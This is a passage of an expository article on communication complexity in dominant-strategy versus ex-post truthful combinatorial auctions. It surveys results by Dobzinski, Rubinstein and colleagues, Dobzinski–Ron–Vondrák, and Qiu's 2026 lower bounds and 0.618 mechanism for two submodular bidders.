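With two bidders, Dobzinski found a much cheaper way in 2016. His conversion turns a truthful mechanism A into a dominant-strategy mechanism with the same allocation rule:

1. Alice and Bob simultaneously announce the number of the menu that each of them creates for the other.
2. Each names a favourite bundle on the menu they now face.
3. They run A.

If all the messages fit some pair of valuations, the outcome is whatever A produces. Otherwise, the first bidder to send a message that fits no valuation gets nothing and pays nothing. The other bidder gets the bundle they named in step 2 and pays its menu price.

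An honest Alice never triggers the penalty, because her messages fit her own valuation. If Bob is consistent too, A gives her a favourite from the menu he announced, by the taxation principle. If he is not, she gets the favourite she named. By lying, she could only get nothing or some bundle at its price on the same menu, which Bob fixed before hearing from her. In the sequential second-price auction, for instance, Bob's menu for Alice is his bid. After the conversion, he has to announce either 0.99 or 1 before he hears her bid. If he announces 1 and later bids 0.99, he wins nothing and Alice buys the item for 1.

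Step 1 takes 2·tax(A) bits, step 2 takes 2m and step 3 takes cc(A). For general valuations, tax(A) ≤ cc(A), so the total is at most 3cc(A) + 2m. With 30 items and cc(A) = 100 bits, the total is at most 360 bits.

The conversion greatly increases communication for gross substitutes bidders. Their VCG auction needs few bits, but it has so many possible menus that announcing one can take more than five million bits when there are 30 items.

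With three bidders, Alice and Carol must work out Bob's menu together, so Carol hears some of Alice's messages while she can still influence Alice's menu. Dobzinski left open whether, with three or more bidders and general valuations, some allocation rule needs few bits in an ex-post equilibrium but exponentially many in dominant strategies.

### Rewarding one message and punishing another

An auction with several rounds is vulnerable if a bidder who has learned something about a rival can still choose whether to help or harm that rival. Rubinstein and colleagues illustrate this with an auction that needs no payments, in which Alice and Bob each get half of the items. In a version with four items, Alice values a and b together at 4, c and d together at 1, and every other pair at 0. For every way of splitting the items into two pairs, Bob values one pair at 5 and the other at 0. Welfare is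 highest if Bob is offered a choice between the pair a and b and the pair c and d, and takes the one he prefers.

Suppose Alice names her favourite pair, and Bob then takes either that pair or the other two items. If Bob chooses according to a valuation, his choice does not depend on which of the two pairs Alice named, so she has no reason to lie. But Bob could instead always take the pair she names.

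| Alice's message | Bob takes | Alice gets | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b" (honest) | a and b | c and d | 1 |
| "c and d" | c and d | a and b | 4 |

This is a contingent strategy, because Bob's reply depends on Alice's message in a way that would not be truthful under any valuation. Alice does better by lying when Bob uses this strategy.

A small change to the auction makes honesty a dominant strategy, and the auction still needs few bits of communication. Alice announces how the items should be split, without saying which half she prefers, and Bob chooses a half. His choice can no longer depend on her preference, and she gets nothing of value if she announces any split other than her true one.

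Rubinstein and colleagues used two copies of the problem, with separate items and values that add across the copies, to show that this repair fails. Bob can use what Alice announces about one copy to decide what to give her in the other. Suppose he gives her the worse half in each copy if she announces both splits honestly, for a total value of 2, but gives her the better half in the first copy if she misreports the second split. Misreporting then gets her 4, even though the second copy is worth nothing to her.

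With 30 items in each copy, the conversation takes about 62 bits. If Bob had to announce his choice for every possible split in advance, he would need 155,117,520 bits. The group proved that every dominant-strategy mechanism for this allocation rule takes exponential communication, whatever payments the designer chooses. The gap can't be more than exponential, because bidders can replace any conversation with simultaneous messages that are at most exponentially longer.

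The proof needs a suitable moment for Bob's contingent strategy, but some branches of the conversation may not have one. For example, an auctioneer might begin by asking Bob whether he has one particular valuation. If he says yes, he has no choices left, and Alice has a dominant strategy from then on.

This result is consistent with Dobzinski's conversion for two bidders because the bidders here have such restricted valuations that Alice can face an exponentially complex choice of menus while the auction requires little communication. The same paper contains the independent proof, mentioned earlier, that adding truthful payments can also increase communication exponentially.

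### Prices that later messages cannot change

Rubinstein and colleagues used an artificial example, but Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák (2022) found the same exponential jump in standard auctions in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*. They also answered Dobzinski's question about more than two bidders by showing that, with three bidders and general valuations, some allocation rule needs only c bits in an ex-post equilibrium but exponentially many in c in dominant strategies.

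Their starting point resembles a stricter taxation principle. Suppose the other bidders' messages in some round are fixed and Bob can send either of two messages. If he could end up with the same bundle after either one, its price must be the same in every continuation. Otherwise the others could act so that he pays more for it after his honest message than after the other one. Under ordinary truthfulness, the price may still depend on what the others reveal later, but here they must settle it before they hear Bob's message.

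A sale of two identical items shows what this requires. Alice values her first item at 10 and a second at either 4 or 6. Bob values his first item at either 8 or 9 and has no use for a second. In all four cases the best allocation gives them one item each. Bob's VCG price is what Alice would gain from a second item, so he should pay 4 or 6.

Suppose Bob's first message reveals whether his value is 8 or 9, while Alice's first message is the same for both of her valuations. After hearing 8, she can continue as if her second item were worth 6, and after hearing 9, as if it were worth 4. If Bob's value is 8, he then makes a profit of 8 − 6 = 2 by being honest and 8 − 4 = 4 by claiming 9. To prevent Bob from gaining by lying in this way, Alice's first message has to reveal her value for a second item.

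Dobzinski and colleagues built a large family of valuations in which the same argument applies to every possible number of items, so Alice's first message must reveal almost her whole valuation. With m identical items and decreasing marginal values, two bidders can find the optimum by a binary search over their marginal values. The VCG payments add little communication, so an ex-post truthful auction needs a number of bits polynomial in log m, while a dominant-strategy auction needs on the order of m log m bits. With a million items, m log m is about 20 million bits, ignoring constant factors, while the binary search takes about 20 steps.

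For gross substitutes bidders, they proved that finding the exact optimum in dominant strategies takes exponential communication, even with two bidders. VCG had seemed to solve the problem for this class. Both results assume that a bidder who wins nothing pays nothing.

For identical items, the difficulty disappears if the auction may fall slightly short of the optimum. For every ε > 0, Dobzinski and colleagues found a dominant-strategy mechanism that guarantees 1 − ε of the optimal welfare, using a number of value queries polynomial in the number of bidders, log m and 1/ε. They left open whether a similar mechanism exists for gross substitutes bidders. The best one they knew for that case, which Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira designed in 2005, has an approximation factor of order √m.

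All these arguments assume that every bidder hears every message. If bidders could send private messages to an auctioneer they trusted, contingent strategies would be harder to carry out. Dobzinski and colleagues knew of only one mechanism in the literature that benefits from private messages, an auction with several copies of each item.

### General valuations leave almost nothing to gain

Dobzinski and colleagues proved that, with general valuations, a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to come within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the optimum, for every constant ε > 0. Ordinary protocols and a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism come within order √m without exponential communication. The lower bound was the first proof that randomness helps dominant-strategy auctions with limited communication. Nobody has proved the same for auctions that are truthful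 only in an ex-post equilibrium.

As in the two-bidder argument about menus, the proof turns a good auction into a good simultaneous protocol and then shows that no such protocol exists. The conversion is not automatic, because some dominant-strategy mechanisms need much less communication when they have a second round. Suppose Alice can win only items from one half of the collection and Bob only items from the other. Each first sends a number that selects two items for the other bidder, and each then takes whichever of their own two items they value more. The numbers come from the bidders' values for items they cannot win, so neither has a reason to lie. This takes order log m bits, but simultaneous messages would need order m log m, because neither bidder would know which of their own values mattered when sending their message.

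That auction ignores almost all the items. A mechanism that must guarantee good welfare for general valuations can make much less use of later rounds. Dobzinski and colleagues call such mechanisms semi-simultaneous. Roughly, a bidder's first message determines what they get and pay, unless it is the one special message that postpones the decision. An ascending auction for a fixed bundle works this way, because a bidder either drops out or stays in for another round.

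Most known deterministic mechanisms already meet the stronger requirement of dominant strategies. In the usual maximal-in-range mechanisms, bidders report all the relevant values in the first round, so they cannot react to one another. The lower bounds for dominant strategies therefore limit how far designers can improve the auctions they know how to build.

### Even gross substitutes bidders lose a growing factor

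In October 2026, Qiu settled the general case up to a constant and extended the impossibility to classes without complements. The bounds apply to deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms that use at most 2^γ bits, where γ is between log m and m. They also require that an honest bidder never loses by taking part and that the auction never pays a bidder. The table shows the approximation factors that no such mechanism can beat, up to a constant, and their values for a million items and γ = 20 (about a million bits).

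| Valuations | Order of the factor | Size before constants |
|---|---|---|
| General | m/γ | 50,000 |
| XOS | (m/γ)^(1/5) | 8.7 |
| Gross substitutes | (m/γ)^(1/7) | 4.7 |

The bound for general valuations is tight because the maximal-in-range mechanism of Qiu and Weinberg reaches order m/γ and is also a dominant-strategy mechanism. The gross substitutes bound also applies to submodular valuations, and the XOS bound to subadditive ones.

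The result for gross-substitutes bidders answers the question that Dobzinski and colleagues left open. An ex-post truthful auction can find the exact optimum for these bidders, but a deterministic dominant-strategy auction with polynomial communication cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of that optimum as the number of items grows.

The numbers in the table show only how the bounds grow. The printed proof rules out factors of η/800, so it gives a meaningful bound only when η exceeds 800. For XOS valuations, η is (m/γ)^(1/5), so m/γ must exceed 800⁵, or about 3.3 × 10^14. For gross substitutes, η is (m/γ)^(1/7), so m/γ must exceed 800⁷, or about 2.1 × 10^20. For general valuations, η is m/(200γ), so m/γ must exceed 160,000.

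### Hidden special bidders

Qiu first constructs auctions that are hard for simultaneous protocols, refining the hard cases of Dobzinski and colleagues. The bidders form groups. Each group has its own set of items, and all the groups share a further pool of items. Only one bidder in each group, the special bidder, values the group's own set highly. Nearly all the possible welfare comes from giving each special bidder that set.

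Ignoring constants, the XOS version with two million items and γ = 20 has 500 groups of ten bidders. Each group's own set contains 2,000 items, and the shared pool contains 198,000. The members of a group all know the same list of about a million sets of 2,000 items, one of which is the group's own set. Each set on the list is assigned to a random member of the group, who values it at 2,000. A bidder values any bundle at the largest number of items it shares with any one of the sets assigned to that bidder.

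The referee knows which set is the group's own but has to learn from the bidders who values it. The bidders know which sets they value but not which one matters, so their messages would have to carry information about most of the list to be useful. If the messages are short, the referee can do little better than guess, and finds the special bidder about one time in ten. Serving all the special bidders would yield 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000. Guessing yields about 100,000 from them, and the pool can add at most 198,000.

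The exponents 1/5 and 1/7 come from making sure that the referee has no other good option. Let each group have η bidders and each set α items. With short messages, the referee should get only a fraction of order 1/η of the optimum, so two other sources of welfare have to stay small:

- The shared pool can contain only about m/η items.
- The other members of a group must not get much value from the group's own set. There are about η of them, so each can value it at only about α/η².

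For XOS bidders, the value in the second condition comes from overlaps between sets on the list. Two random sets of α items, drawn from about m/η, share about α²η/m items. To keep all the overlaps among 2^γ sets at about the same level, this number has to be of order γ. Setting both α/η² and α²η/m equal to γ gives

α = γη² and m/γ = η⁵.

Gross substitutes valuations are much more restricted, so Qiu uses a family of matroids that Maria-Florina Balcan and Nicholas Harvey constructed in 2011. These matroids need a larger pool, of order α³/γ² items. Setting this equal to m/η, again with α = γη², gives m/γ = η⁷. General valuations allow a bidder to value a set only when they get all of it, so overlaps between sets cause no problem. The sets and the pool then each need only order γ items, and η can be of order m/γ.

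### What a first message has to guarantee

The remaining step is to show that a good dominant-strategy auction would solve this problem with simultaneous messages. Qiu adds one item that is valuable to any single bidder but worth little compared with total welfare. For general valuations, winning the whole collection serves the same purpose.

Suppose that in the first round where a player's message depends on their valuation, Alice can send X or Y, and Bob sends the same message whether the extra item is worth almost nothing or a fortune to him. He can then continue as though it were worth almost nothing if Alice sends X, and as though it were worth a fortune if she sends Y.

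Suppose Alice values the item at 100, and honesty requires her to send Y. The auction has to give the item to Bob to keep welfare high, and Alice gets nothing, since the auction never pays bidders. If she instead sends X and imitates a bidder with a lower value, say 30, she wins the item. She pays at most 30, because honest bidders never lose by taking part, so lying earns her at least 70. To prevent this, Bob's first message has to reveal something about his value for the extra item, and the same is true of every bidder except Alice.

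As a bidder's value for the extra item rises in tiny steps, the bidder's first message changes at some step from P to Q. The bidder's valuation is almost the same just below and just above this step. The others could respond normally to Q and as harmfully as possible to P. Honesty must still be best for the bidder just below the step, so sending P must guarantee that bidder almost as much profit as Q would bring in normal play, whatever the others do afterwards.

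### Doubling the hidden set

This guarantee may be worthless if the auction charges the special bidder nearly the full value of the set. In the 2022 proof, bidders had all-or-nothing values, so any guaranteed profit meant the bidder would receive a complete set. But an XOS or gross substitutes bidder could make a small profit from just a few items.

Qiu solves this by having each bidder double the value of a few sets, chosen at random from their list, before sending a message. The list is so long that a short message almost never rules out that the hidden set was doubled. A bidder who had doubled the hidden set's value could therefore almost always have sent the same message as the special bidder.

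In the example, suppose the auction gives the special bidder the group's own set, which they value at 2,000 and pay at most 2,000 for. A bidder who valued this set at 4,000 could imitate the special bidder and profit by at least 2,000, so honesty has to earn that bidder about as much. By the argument about P and Q, the first message then guarantees a value of about 2,000 whatever the others do.

In the simultaneous protocol, each bidder sends only their first message. For each message, the referee picks the valuation with the highest guaranteed value among those that fit it, and then runs the rest of the auction with these valuations standing in for the bidders' real ones. Within each group, the referee gives the group's own set to one bidder, with probabilities proportional to the values their stand-ins obtained. The special bidder's stand-in has a high guaranteed value, and the shared pool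 has too few items for the other stand-ins to match it in most groups. The special bidder therefore gets the set often enough to contradict the bound for simultaneous protocols.

Qiu notes that simultaneous protocols come within a factor of order m^(1/3) of the optimum for subadditive bidders, so this reduction cannot be used to show that dominant-strategy auctions do worse than that. The best known deterministic auctions of this kind achieve a factor close to √m.

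The many-bidder bounds do not extend to lotteries over mechanisms. For XOS bidders, the mechanism of Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla is a lottery over dominant-strategy mechanisms, and its approximation factor of (log log m)² is far better than any deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism can achieve.

### Two bidders, with randomness allowed

Qiu calls a mechanism universally dominant-strategy if it chooses at random among deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms. Even these mechanisms need exponential communication to guarantee 0.9999 of the optimum for only two bidders with weighted matroid rank valuations. In this subclass of gross substitutes, each item has a weight, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the heaviest independent set inside it.

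The proof grew out of Qiu's bound of 15/16 for simultaneous protocols. Suppose, ignoring small corrections, that there are 80 items and Alice holds an exponentially long string of bits. Each position in the string corresponds to a different division of the items into two parts of 30 and two of 10. Only Bob knows which position matters.

Alice can use at most 40 items, including at most 30 from the first large part and one of the small parts combined. The bit in the relevant position determines which small part counts toward the limit of 30. Bob can use the whole second large part and any ten items from the small parts. If Alice gets the first large part and the small part that doesn't count toward that limit, she and Bob can use 40 items each, for a welfare of 80. If she gets the other small part instead, welfare is 70. A referee who does not know the bit can get only 75 on average, or 15/16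 of the optimum.

For the dominant-strategy bound, Qiu adds two very valuable items that force both bidders to reveal something in the first round, much as the extra item did before. Bob also now values each item in one of the small parts at 1/3 if Alice's bit is 0 and at 2/3 if it is 1. Alice gains nothing from these items if her bit is 0 and gains 1 from each if it is 1. The best allocation therefore gives them to Bob exactly when he values them less.

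In an ex-post truthful auction this is not a problem, because Alice's two valuations give Bob two different menus. But suppose she sends the same first message for both. She can then continue with one valuation if Bob's first message indicates the low value, and with the other if it indicates the high value. Bob can now choose between the two outcomes as if they were on a single menu. To keep him honest, the auction must give him at least as many of the disputed items when he values them more, unless it misallocates one of the very valuable items, which loses even more welfare. So it must get at least one of the two cases wrong. Avoiding this requires Alice's first message to reveal most of her string.

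The threshold is as high as 0.9999 because the two added items account for most of the welfare, so mistakes with the disputed items reduce it only slightly. Qiu reports that the language model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated this proof when given the simultaneous bound, and that Qiu supplied the ideas for generalising it to many bidders.

In the other direction, Qiu found a universally dominant-strategy mechanism that guarantees (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 of the optimal welfare for two submodular bidders. It was the first truthful mechanism with polynomial communication to beat 1/2 for these bidders, even under the ex-post definition. It works as follows:

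1. Each item independently goes to Alice for free with probability 0.382, to Bob for free with probability 0.382, and up for sale with probability 0.236.
2. Alice and Bob simultaneously report how much each item for sale would add to the value of their free items.
3. Whoever reports more for an item may buy it at the price the other reported. Each bidder then buys the set they like best from the items they may buy.

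Steps 2 and 3 adapt an auction that Giannis Fikioris and Dimitris Fotakis described in 2020. Both bidders send their reports at the same time, so neither can react to the other's, and each bidder's later purchases affect only that bidder. Alice gains nothing by exaggerating her values, since that would only let her buy items at prices above any value they could add for her. If she understated her values, she might lose the right to buy something she wanted.

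If Alice values every item at 1 and Bob values them all at 0, she gets her free items and buys everything for sale, so welfare is 0.382 + 0.236 = 0.618 of the optimum. More free items would leave fewer for the auction to allocate to the right bidder. The free items matter when returns decrease sharply, for example when each bidder wants just one item and does not care which. Without free items, both would report the same value for everything, neither would have the right to buy, and welfare would be 0. With many items, the random free ones almost certainly satisfy both bidders.

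The guarantee does not extend to subadditive bidders, because the sale takes place after bidders have received free items. A submodular bidder still has decreasing returns at that point, but a subadditive bidder who already owns one item may treat two others as complements, as in the three-item example at the beginning. The argument against exaggerating then fails.
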